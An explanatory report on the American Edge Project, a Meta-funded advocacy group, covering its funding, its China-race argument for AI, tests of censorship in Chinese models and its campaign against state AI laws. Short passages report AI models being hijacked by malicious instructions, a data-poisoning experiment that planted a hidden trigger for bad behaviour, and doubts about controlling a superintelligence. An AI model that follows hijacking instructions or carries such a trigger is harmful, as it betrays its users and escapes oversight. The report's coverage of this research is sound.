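# The American Edge Project on AI policy and competition with China

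## Who runs and pays for the American Edge Project

The American Edge Project (AEP) is a US advocacy group that campaigns against restrictive regulation of technology companies. It started in December 2019 with money from Facebook (now Meta) and has its office in Vienna, Virginia. From 2020 to 2022 it fought bills in Congress that would have tightened antitrust law for the largest technology firms. Since about 2024 its main subject has been artificial intelligence (AI). AEP argues that the United States is in a race with China and could lose if it imposes heavy rules at home. It makes that case through advertisements, opinion polls, reports and newspaper articles.

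Over its first six tax years, AEP reported income of about $168 million. Tax records and press reports together trace $38 million of this to Facebook. The source of the other $130 million or so, more than three-quarters of the total, is not publicly known.

### Members, directors and staff

On its home page, the American Edge Project calls itself a coalition of domestic organisations that promote and protect American innovation. It had 24 members, according to *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust*, published in May 2022 by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project. They included the conservative think tank Center for Individual Freedom, the National Black Chamber of Commerce, the Hispanic Heritage Foundation, and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies.

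Three directors, not these organisations, govern AEP and hold all the votes. In its first tax return, which the website Siviq reproduces, AEP reported that it had no members or stockholders and that no one outside the board had to approve its decisions. The president is Bradley Smith, a former chair of the Federal Election Commission and a long-standing opponent of campaign finance regulation (not the Microsoft executive). The other two directors are Susana Martinez, a former Republican governor of New Mexico, and Christopher Carney, a former Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania. In the year to October 2025, each received about $60,000 for an average of three hours' work a week, according to Grantable's *American Edge*, a profile drawn from the group's tax filings.

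Doug Kelly has been chief executive since September 2021. He was previously technology director of the Democratic National Committee and executive director of the Ohio Democratic Party. He is the only officer who works full time, and AEP paid him $294,000 in the year to October 2025. Cause IQ's profile of the group, *American Edge*, lists one employee for 2023.

AEP operates more like a political campaign than a think tank, and outside firms do most of its work. It spent $30.4 million in the year to October 2023, of which $28.8 million went to contractors other than lawyers, accountants and managers, according to Intellispect, which compiles tax filings. The contractors include FP1 Strategies, Cavalry and Global Strategy Group for strategy and media, and Rational 360 for "field programs".

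AEP's sister organization, the American Edge Foundation, was formed in April 2020. Its stated purpose is to research and teach the importance of American leadership in technology. As a 501(c)(3) charity, it could accept tax-deductible gifts, which AEP cannot. But its tax return for the period ending October 2020, in Siviq's *American Edge Foundation*, shows no income, spending or activity.

### How the donors stay anonymous

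AEP is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4). Such groups pay no income tax on donations and must work mainly for a public purpose, which for AEP is education and advocacy on the benefits of American technology. Each year AEP files a public return, Form 990, that covers its income, spending, officers' pay and grants. A separate schedule covers large contributors, but the public version omits their names. Siviq's copy of AEP's first return has the word "RESTRICTED" in place of the donor's name and address.

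Critics call this kind of funding dark money, meaning money spent to influence politics through groups that don't have to name their donors. The term does not imply that a group broke the law. When AEP's existence became public, Common Dreams (2020) pointed out that many political groups use the same form, including the National Rifle Association.

AEP spends the money mostly on issue advertising, which argues for or against a policy rather than a candidate. Television stations keep public records of these purchases. The FCC, which regulates broadcasting, hosts such records online in its *Political Files* (2023), which include AEP orders from February 2023 that a station filed under non-candidate issue advertisements. A viewer can therefore find out that AEP paid for a spot, but not necessarily who funded AEP.

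### The money, year by year

AEP's financial year runs from November to October, so press reports sometimes assign the same money to different years. The figures below come from Grantable, and the last column summarizes the evidence about donors.

| Year ending October | Income | Spending | Who gave the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.0 million | $2.7 million | Facebook, by a strong inference |
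| 2021 | $34.0 million | $21.6 million | Facebook, according to a source who spoke to CNBC |
| 2022 | $47.5 million | $46.8 million | Not publicly known |
| 2023 | $31.9 million | $30.4 million | Not publicly known |
| 2024 | $24.1 million | $34.0 million | Not publicly known |
| 2025 | $26.1 million | $28.2 million | Not publicly known |

AEP's tax return for its first year, from 10 December 2019 to 31 October 2020, records a single donation of $4 million. In May 2020 a Facebook spokesperson told the *Washington Post* that the company was "contributing to" the group. The Tech Transparency Project concluded that Facebook was the sole funder, which follows if the contribution the spokesperson mentioned arrived before the end of October. The conclusion conflicts with an August 2020 CNBC headline that credited AEP with "other silent investors" besides Facebook. Perhaps others had promised money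 but not yet paid it, or perhaps CNBC was wrong. Either way, the evidence covers only those eleven months and doesn't show whether Facebook was the only donor afterwards.

For the second year, the evidence linking the money to Facebook comes from journalism. CNBC reported in May 2023 that Facebook had given $34 million. The tax return listed the amount but not the donor, and a source identified Facebook to CNBC, according to a summary of the story in The Daily Upside's *Meta Bankrolled Influential Anti-Antitrust Lobbying Group*. This is weaker evidence than a company's own statement, though the figure equals almost all of AEP's income for the year.

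Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, a 2024 article in a publication that covers AI policy, described the source of the $47.5 million as unknown, and the three later returns do not name any donors either. Without investment income, the totals for 2024 and 2025 are exactly $24 million and $26 million. Such round sums suggest a few very large donations rather than many small ones, but they do not identify the donors.

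Transformer calls AEP "Meta-funded", which is well supported for 2019 to 2021. AEP's AI campaign came later, in years for which no donor is on record. Meta has opposed much AI regulation and AEP's message suits it, so it may well have kept funding the group. But that is still a guess about the source of roughly $50 million in income in 2024 and 2025.

AEP depends on its donors from year to year. Its assets fell from $16.0 million in October 2023 to $4.1 million in October 2025, enough for less than two months of spending at the latest rate.

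### The antitrust campaign as a model

AEP's first advertisement, in August 2020, showed how technology had kept people in touch during the pandemic and mentioned no policy. AEP's tone changed in June 2021, when the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills on technology. Among other things, the bills would have required large platforms to let users move their data elsewhere and restricted platforms that compete with the businesses they host. A Senate bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, aimed to stop dominant platforms from favouring their own products.

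On 23 June 2021, AEP responded to the House bills with a list of five ways it said they would let China win over the United States. In August it released "Who Will Lead?", a television spot that showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia beside a warning that "overreaching bills will strengthen our adversaries". The Tech Transparency Project estimated that six weeks of national airtime for this spot alone cost about $1 million. The watchdog objected that AEP had conflated the profits of American technology firms with the country's defences against cyberattack, and that nothing showed how regulating Facebook would help North Korea. That objection is fair as applied to the advertisement, which asserted the link without explaining it.

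AEP took its talking points from polls, including five it commissioned from the research company Ipsos between October 2020 and September 2021. In one, 81% of voters thought it dangerous for the United States to fall behind other countries in technology, a figure AEP's advisers quoted in opinion articles. That question did not ask about antitrust. When Vox and Data for Progress asked in 2021 about breaking up the big technology companies, 59% were in favour.

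Estimates of AEP's advertising spending vary. CNBC put it at about $5 million in 2020 and $10 million in 2021. The Tech Transparency Project traced $5.4 million by 10 December 2021, including nearly $3 million for television and $935,000 to sponsor newsletters that congressional staff read. AEP's first return shows total spending of $2.7 million up to October 2020, so CNBC's figure for that year can be right only if AEP spent much of the money in November and December. Supporters of the bills spent far less on advertising, under $200,000 over the same period according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

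Congress passed two of the six House bills in December 2022, one on merger filing fees and one on which courts hear states' antitrust cases. The bills that would have regulated the large platforms, including the Senate bill, never became law. It is impossible to tell how much AEP contributed to their failure, because other industry groups and the companies also lobbied against them. AEP's 2024 AI advertisements again combined the threat from China, the small business owner and a request to write to Congress.

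### The charge of imitation grass roots

Opinion articles caused more trouble for AEP than advertisements did. In May 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that AEP had paid to place columns in local newspapers around the country under the names of local business figures, so that opposition to the bills would appear to be grassroots. The *Washington Examiner*'s "Facebook secretly funded campaign to kill anti-Big Tech legislation" repeated the story for conservative readers. "Secretly" slightly overstates it, since Facebook had admitted two years earlier that it was contributing, but the amounts were secret, as was the fact that Facebook was the only donor in the first year.

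The accusation dates from AEP's founding. In May 2020 an unnamed person familiar with the plan told the *Post* that it was a "fake grass-roots" effort, Common Dreams reported. Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group, saw it as Facebook's way of fighting back against an antitrust investigation. A month later ten organisations, including Public Citizen, asked Mark Zuckerberg to close AEP down.

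AEP's grants are the best evidence for the charge. In its first year AEP gave eight coalition members between $7,500 and $25,000 each, $100,000 in all. Karen Kerrigan, whose Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council received $15,000, wrote in the *Orange County Register* that the Senate bill would make small businesses "collateral damage". Four other recipients, one of which normally posted about drug prices, tweeted the same AEP advertisement with the same hashtag within two days in the autumn of 2020. The Tech Transparency Project found four more members that took money directly from Facebook, and concluded that Facebook funded at least half the coalition in some way. Eight of those twelve members count only if AEP's grants are treated as Facebook's money, which is reasonable for 2020 if Facebook was then AEP's only donor.

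However, a $10,000 grant may reward an opinion that the recipient already held. The recipients were existing organisations, and several opposed regulation on principle, as the Tech Transparency Project itself acknowledged of the Center for Individual Freedom. Grants have also made up less than 1% of AEP's spending, at about $1.2 million over six years. In the year to October 2025, AEP made 14 grants worth $160,000 in total, and 12 of the recipients had also received money the year before.

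AEP says its purpose is to inform the public. Kelly told Transformer in 2024 that China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader and that AEP was running "a comprehensive campaign to inform people about the threat to our future". His statement did not mention Meta.

### What readers learn about the funding

AEP's texts on AI generally do not mention Meta's funding. Neither its December 2024 policy brief on competition with China nor its 2025 article in FedScoop, a news site about government technology, mentions it. The passages on AEP's home page that describe the group and its coalition do not name any funder.

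In October 2020 the Lexington Institute, a defence think tank that had received AEP's largest grant that year, published a 21-page report on why national security requires a strong technology sector. A note on the last page stated that AEP had paid for the report, but readers would have had to look elsewhere to learn that Facebook was behind AEP. This funding does not determine whether AEP's claims about China are true, but it is relevant to how much weight a reader should give AEP's choice of evidence, because a company with a direct stake in the outcome paid for at least part of the group's work.

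### Meta's open super PAC

In September 2025, Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project under its own name. The project is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give money to them directly, and it focuses on state elections. According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, Meta pointed to the more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators had introduced in 2025 as the reason for the move, and promised to support candidates of either party who favour AI development and American technology companies. Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, and the Republican strategist Brian Baker run the super PAC.

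AEP argues about policy and reported no campaign activity for or against candidates in its first return, whereas the super PAC exists to get people elected. Meta announced the super PAC publicly, with a statement from its vice-president for public policy, but its money reached AEP through a structure that keeps donors' names off the public record. Neither Baker nor Hilltop appears among AEP's officers, but Baker's language is similar to that of AEP's advertisements. Baker spoke of legislators who would champion America's technological future and "not cede it to global adversaries".

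The super PAC did not immediately replace AEP. AEP existed and was meeting its obligations on 10 September 2026, when the tax authorities received its latest return, which still listed Kelly as chief executive. The return covers spending only up to October 2025. If AEP keeps to its usual timetable, the authorities will not receive its accounts for the following year until September 2027.

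## The argument that the United States must beat China in AI

The American Edge Project's December 2024 policy brief, *Democratic vs. Authoritarian AI Models*, is the fullest statement of the race argument. The argument has four steps. China has a funded plan to lead the world in technology. Technology reflects its makers' values, and Chinese law requires AI companies to promote "socialist core values". Whoever supplies the world's AI also sets its standards, because countries that build their banks, factories and phone networks on one supplier's systems come to depend on that supplier. The United States must therefore lead in the AI it sells and the AI it gives away.

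AEP's main precedent is Huawei, the Chinese company that won a dominant share of the 5G market with low prices and fast deployment before Western governments reacted. AEP saw the same pattern in AI, where Alibaba Cloud had released more than 100 free models in 29 languages and charged $0.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for Qwen 2.5, against $4.40 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Doug Kelly told Fox News that if America lost, "authoritarian Chinese systems will write the future". The Huawei example supports the third step, but several countries later excluded the company from their 5G networks, so this kind of dependence can be undone, though at a high cost.

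CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, shares the worry and describes two ways in which Chinese AI could harm the United States. The Communist Party could use the systems directly, for example for espionage or cyberattacks, or other countries could come to rely on the systems because they are released for free or sold at low prices.

Kelly made a stronger claim in his FedScoop article of about August 2025, which ended with requests to Congress. He argued that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields, would gain a "possibly irreversible advantage", and that the next 24 months would decide the outcome. His language was milder by March 2026. The radio station Talk 107.3 reported in *AI Race Heats Up* (2026) that he compared AI to electricity and the microchip and predicted that the leading country would shape global power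 for decades.

The brief and the FedScoop article describe different kinds of race. In the brief, the two countries compete for customers over many years, and a country that loses customers can win them back. In the FedScoop article, the race has a finish line. Evidence that Chinese models are popular or censored supports the brief's version but gives little support to the article's.

### The comparison of Chinese and American models

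For the brief, AEP put the same questions on six topics to three Chinese models and three American ones: xAI's Grok 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's ChatGPT. When a model refused or gave a vague reply, AEP asked again, often in different words. It reported that the American models answered every question in detail.

| Topic | Hunyuan-Large (Tencent) | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | ChatGLM-4 (Zhipu AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
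| Tiananmen Square in 1989 | Refused, then claimed that no one died | Deleted the question and showed an error | Denied the deaths, then stopped answering |
| Repression of Uyghurs | Called the claims a political conspiracy | Called the claims false, briefly acknowledged abuses, then showed an error | Partly acknowledged abuses, then erased the answer |
| UN criticism of both countries' human rights records | Gave criticism of the US only | Gave criticism of the US, began on China, then broke off | Gave criticism of the US, refused on China |
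| China's role in spreading authoritarian rule | Denied it | Described six ways in which China helps | Mentioned exports of surveillance tools, then erased the answer |
| Taiwan | Called it part of China | Showed an error, then warned of consequences for supporters of independence | Denied that it is independent, then erased the answer |
| Criticism of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Refused for both | Criticised Biden, then showed an error on Xi | Criticised Biden, refused on Xi |

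The pattern is clear but less consistent than AEP's summary suggests. AEP writes that the Chinese models gave detailed criticism of Biden and censored any criticism of Xi, but Hunyuan refused to criticise either man. Qwen2's frank answer about authoritarian rule is another exception.

AEP chose topics "where differences in approach were likely to emerge". This is a sensible way to find out whether censorship exists, but it cannot show how common it is in ordinary use. Chatbots also vary their answers to the same question, and AEP neither scored the replies nor reported how many times it asked each question. It asked follow-up questions only when a model was evasive, which gave the Chinese models more chances to produce a damaging quotation. Hunyuan, for example, claimed that no one died at Tiananmen after refusing twice to answer. AEP sometimes summarised the American answers instead of reproducing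 them, on the grounds that anyone could look them up. One of the three American models belongs to Meta, AEP's original funder.

The most serious problem is that AEP tested chat services and drew conclusions about models. It used Hunyuan and Qwen2 through demonstration pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ChatGLM through its own website. A language model only produces text, so the software around it must have deleted the user's question or frozen the screen, and someone who downloads the model does not get that software. The false statements about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs are better evidence about the models, since the models probably wrote them.

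AEP also wrote that the Chinese models "learn over time" and became less candid with frequent use. Models like these do not retrain themselves on one user's questions. A more likely explanation is that the service restricted a user who kept asking about banned subjects.

### Later studies of censorship

Pan and Xu (2026) have since confirmed AEP's main finding with better methods. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, they asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or different customer tastes cannot fully explain it. Some answers were made up. One Chinese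 model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

The two groups differed less in accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than some American models, at around 8%. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the differences. They also tested the models through APIs, so their results may not reflect what users of the consumer services see. In manual tests, they found that services also censored whole conversations and accounts, which is consistent with the vanishing answers in AEP's recordings.

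At least some models remain censored when someone downloads them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models treat Taiwan's sovereignty, cites research on DeepSeek's R1 in which censorship persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on R1's answers. This suggests that the censorship comes from R1's training, not just from a filter on DeepSeek's service. The research supports AEP's "Trojan horse" claim better than anything in the brief does.

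Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, isolated the political element by changing only the country in a request. Chinese models refused requests about China much more often than requests about a foreign or fictional place, even among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles the priorities of China's internet censors, who worry more about collective action than complaints. But the overall gap between Chinese and American models depended on which models the researchers included, and the strictest models were not the hardest to bypass.

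Censorship in Chinese models can also vary by language. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. It found little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. AEP fears that Chinese AI will carry Party values to the developing world, but this evidence suggests that many users there would see little of them. DeepSeek did worse in an earlier CAISI evaluation, giving four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

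A model may refuse to answer for reasons other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages, canned replies and refusals that the model generates. Some generated refusals occurred because the model did not recognise the politician. France's Mistral was among the models that generated refusals most often.

There is also evidence for AEP's broader premise that models carry their makers' values. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and found that the portrayals varied by the model's region of origin. But American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, which gives reason to doubt AEP's assumption that they share a single set of "American values."

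### Where the $1.4 trillion comes from

AEP's only evidence that China has a funded plan is a figure of $1.4 trillion, which it applies to all technology in one place and to AI in another. The brief gives it as the size of a plan "to dominate global technology by 2030". In a separate report on AI competition, which Florida Politics covered, AEP described the same sum as "state investment" behind China's pursuit of AI supremacy, and Kelly called it a "strategic push for AI dominance".

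The brief links to a May 2020 Bloomberg story, also published as Bloomberg Law's *China Has a New $1.4 Trillion Plan to Overtake U.S. in Tech* (2020). It reported that China would invest an estimated $1.4 trillion over six years to 2025 in everything from wireless networks to AI. The full text, still available as ThePrint's *China's got a new plan to overtake the US in tech*, attributes the estimate, which includes high-speed rail and power lines, to the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a government-backed research institute.

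That March, CCID had published *White paper on the development of "New Infrastructure Construction"* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which estimated the direct investment that seven fields would need. The estimates add up to almost exactly 10 trillion yuan, or $1.4 trillion at the exchange rate Bloomberg used.

| Field | Trillion yuan | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-speed and urban rail | 4.5 | 45% |
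| 5G networks | 2.5 | 25% |
| Data centres | 1.5 | 15% |
| Industrial internet | 0.65 | 7% |
| High-voltage power lines | 0.5 | 5% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0.22 | 2% |
| Charging points for electric cars | 0.09 | 1% |

AI's share is therefore about $31 billion. Adding data centres, which AI needs, brings it to about $240 billion, still a sixth of the total. The figures were also projections, not a budget. For example, Wen and colleagues got the rail figure by multiplying 5,000 kilometres of new track a year by 150 million yuan per kilometre over six years.

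"State investment" is also wrong. Wen and colleagues recommended that most of the money come from non-government investors and warned against large-scale government spending. Wong noted in *How Can Foreign Technology Investors Benefit from China's New Infrastructure Plan?* that the programme relied much more on private investment than China's 2008 stimulus had. The 2030 date is the target year in a separate AI plan that China adopted in 2017, and does not come from Bloomberg's story either.

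AEP's brief describes the $1.4 trillion about as loosely as some other sources do. Wong also described it as a public spending programme, and CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a research centre at Georgetown University, called it investment in China's domestic technology sector. The report on AI competition is much less accurate, overstating the AI component by a factor of about 45, or six if data centres count as AI.

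### Whether China is in the same race

Testimony to a House committee in April 2026 offers better evidence of a funded Chinese programme. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described a new $138 billion state venture capital fund whose main targets include robotics and other physical uses of AI. China is also trying to build a semiconductor industry that can operate without American technology, an effort Chan compared to the Manhattan Project.

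But Chan's testimony undercuts the FedScoop version of the argument. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, let alone superintelligence. They want to use AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and they care more about cheap models, wide adoption and robots than about having the most capable system.

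Some testimony supports AEP's side. Chan acknowledged that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI, and that China's military has long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. At the same hearing, Mahmood said in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) that China hoped to overtake the United States by 2030 and was cheating to do it. Mahmood works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. One example was the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI. Another was distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic, an American company, had traced more than 16 million such exchanges with its Claude models to about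 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

This is good evidence that Chinese companies want to match the best American models, but not that Beijing is trying to build a superintelligence, since a government could want the same models for its factories and its army. Chan's description fits AEP's original brief much better, because that brief was about a contest over adoption. But even in adoption, China's advantage is uncertain. Surveys of AI use in the two countries contradict one another, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* from CSIS, another Washington think tank.

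### How far behind China is

In the brief, AEP claimed that Chinese open-weight models were "already outperforming Western models on key benchmarks". That may have been true of particular tests in 2024, but the United States led in broader comparisons. Mahmood cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. CAISI considered it the most capable Chinese model so far, but it did worse in the agency's private tests than DeepSeek's report had suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at its release but behind the best American models.

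CAISI is part of a government that wants to promote American AI. When it released its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, published a statement in which the commerce secretary said that "American AI dominates". White House economists also found that the United States was keeping its lead, according to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026). Still, Epoch AI's estimate and Chan's "several months or more" are close to CAISI's figure. None of these comparisons can cover models that companies have not released.

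The United States has an even greater advantage in investment. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, Chan testified, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. American limits on chip sales have also left Chinese laboratories short of computing power.

The best case for AEP's alarm is that an American lead of seven or eight months is short. China is making up some of its chip shortage. Domestic suppliers had 41% of its AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. TIME's *6 Graphs That Show Who's Really Winning the US–China AI Race* describes the American lead as potentially fragile.

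Mahmood argued that distillation explains why the gap has stayed so steady, since a copy always comes a little later than the original. If so, the United States has less reason to worry about losing, because copying can keep a country close behind the leader but is a poor way to overtake it. Chan thought that distillation explained only part of China's progress and that Chinese laboratories were also producing real innovations. That would make overtaking more plausible, though the figures for 2026 show no sign of it yet.

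### Whether the winner could control a superintelligence

A superintelligent system would give its builder an advantage only if the builder could control it. AEP's brief does not discuss the problem of control. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker argued that AGI matters more than competition with China and that perhaps 1,000 days remained to prepare for it. Kelly gave a slightly shorter timetable but put competition with China first.

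The best evidence for AEP's position is that American models are harder to hijack. Axios reported that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. If someone is going to build a superintelligence, this is a reason to prefer that an American company does it. But the test measured how well today's models resist outsiders, not whether their makers could direct a system much more capable than themselves.

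Mahmood raised two further problems to argue for better protection of American laboratories. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that define it, would have all its abilities at almost no cost, and insiders believe that foreign states already steal weights regularly. A rival could also tamper with the training data. In an October 2025 experiment, researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with 13 billion parameters. Both possibilities weaken the claim that being first brings a lasting advantage, because someone else could copy the winner's system or influence it.

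Competition may make AI harder to control if companies skip tests to stay ahead. A supporter of the race could answer that a country with a comfortable lead has more time for testing than one level with its rival. That is a fair argument for having a lead, but it works only if developers are willing to give up some of it for safety.

### The 24-month forecast

Kelly's 24 months end in about August 2027, so by December 2026 two-thirds of the time had passed. AI had improved very quickly, as he expected. But American companies still had the strongest public models, with the best Chinese ones some months behind, and neither side had an advantage that looked irreversible. CAISI's figure of eight months and Epoch AI's average of seven come from different sets of tests, so the difference between them does not show a trend.

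Kelly's forecast could still come true, since a breakthrough in the remaining eight months might decide the race. So far, though, the evidence favours the slower race described in AEP's 2024 brief over the short one described in the FedScoop article. Kelly's deadline will have been wrong if Chinese models are still seven or eight months behind in August 2027 and still able to catch up.

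## The campaign against AI regulation and state AI laws

In February 2024 the American Edge Project (AEP) began running Facebook advertisements against AI regulation. By June it had run more than 150 and spent between $150,000 and $190,000, according to Transformer, which took the figures from Meta's public advertisement library. Between 6 and 7.5 million people saw the advertisements, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per person. The Facebook campaign accounted for roughly 0.5 per cent of the $34 million AEP spent in the year to October 2024.

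The advertisements repeatedly warned that regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. One called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Many urged readers to write to their representatives at once, and AEP supplied a template letter. The letter cited China's growing lead in AI patent filings, a weak measure of who is ahead, and asked lawmakers to consider the unintended consequences of "anti-innovation legislation in Washington". The advertisements never identified the legislation that people who sent the letter were opposing.

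Doug Kelly did not name a bill in his reply to Transformer either. He cited China's $1.4 trillion plan and argued that "it matters greatly which country builds the future." He also said intelligence officials had long warned that losing the technological edge would endanger the economy and national security.

AEP's television advertisements were gentler. "Sarah", about the founder of a software company, ran during the presidential debate on CNN on 27 June 2024 and was one of eight national spots that night, according to the American Edge Project's *Highlights Importance of U.S. Leadership in AI and Innovation*. In "Game Changer", the owner of a beverage company credits AI with making her business more efficient and asks leaders to "protect America's competitive edge". The script, which AEP also published, does not mention regulation. A third spot, "Values", ran on cable, streaming services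 and social media from May 2025 and was about the race with China. AEP told the news site Axios that the spot had a seven-figure budget (*New ad on the AI race*, 2025), which would be at least five times the cost of the Facebook campaign.

AEP also sponsored political newsletters, as it had during the antitrust campaign. In 2024 it became "launch partner" of a new technology policy section at Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress.

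### From "light-touch" rules to a pause on state laws

At first, in its December 2024 policy brief, the American Edge Project asked for "light-touch" regulation without explaining which rules would qualify. It cited the European Union's AI Act and the 743 AI bills that federal and state lawmakers had introduced that year as examples of the opposite.

The brief argued that regulation might help China by making American products more expensive. AEP wrote that 16% of companies in Europe and the developing world would switch to Chinese technology if that happened. It linked the figure to a September 2023 Forbes column that, judging by its title, was about American antitrust regulators, so the underlying research may not have covered AI rules.

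In his FedScoop article from about August 2025, Kelly asked Congress to write President Trump's AI Action Plan into law, pause state AI regulation for five to ten years, and keep fair use for training data. The White House had published the plan that July. It listed policies for federal agencies, and a later president could drop it. Even a five-year pause would have lasted three years longer than the 24-month race for superintelligence that Kelly described.

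Fair use is the doctrine in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. AI companies rely on it to train models on unlicensed books, articles and images. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta in a lawsuit by authors over its Llama models, but added that training on protected works without permission would often be illegal. By December 2026 courts had not settled whether such training is generally fair use.

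AEP's recommendations became less precise again in December 2025, when it published a report on AI in the 50 states with the Technology Councils of North America (TECNA), an association of regional industry groups. Their press release, *AI is Fueling Jobs, Investment, and Growth Across All 50 States*, recommended "temporarily pausing state-level over-regulation", but gave no length for the pause and no test for what counts as over-regulation. It also recommended more electricity, faster permits for data centres and easier immigration for skilled workers.

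American Edge Project and TECNA (2026) launched a scorecard of the states in a January 2026 press release that does not mention the pause. Kelly instead called for a "single playbook", in which the federal government would set "broad AI guardrails" and remove regulatory barriers while the states worked on power supply, training and the use of AI. He did not describe the guardrails, and his plan gave the states no part in writing rules.

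### What Congress and the White House did

Kelly's August 2025 request for a moratorium of "five to ten years" came about a month after the Senate had rejected the same idea by 99 votes to 1. In May 2025 the House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promoted a version in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly accepted a five-year compromise and then led the effort to remove the provision. She said it could allow big technology companies to "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025).

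Supporters tried again that autumn. By 17 November, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption (the use of federal law to override state law) to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a paper from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Trump publicly backed a single federal standard, but the attempt failed.

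On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that earlier attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws had drawn criticism from both parties and from some governors. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. In this one, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress.

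The White House published that four-page proposal on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*). It also opposed "open-ended liability" for AI companies and any new regulatory body, according to Mollenkamp's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* explains that states would have kept some powers, including those over child protection, zoning and their own purchases of AI.

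In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would combine preemption with a national regulatory framework. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that no preemption law would pass without support from both parties. In August, the Fortune opinion article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) warned that the dispute over preemption could block federal rules that were needed anyway.

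By early December 2026, three major proposals on the most advanced AI were before Congress: a revised bill from Trahan called the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. According to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. All three therefore differ from what AEP asked for in 2025.

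The White House and AEP both wanted faster permits for data centres and "sandboxes", which exempt companies from certain rules while they test products. But these ideas were already in the Action Plan, which AEP was asking Congress to adopt, so AEP may just have been repeating the administration's policy. Nothing on record credits AEP with a role in the votes, the executive order or the March framework.

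### No position on particular state laws

AEP has no public position on record on any of the four measures at the centre of the state debate. California's SB 1047 would have regulated how companies develop the largest models. Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations opposed it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, but Meta's opposition does not show what AEP thought of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, a milder law based on transparency. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Colorado's 2024 AI Act covers discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending.

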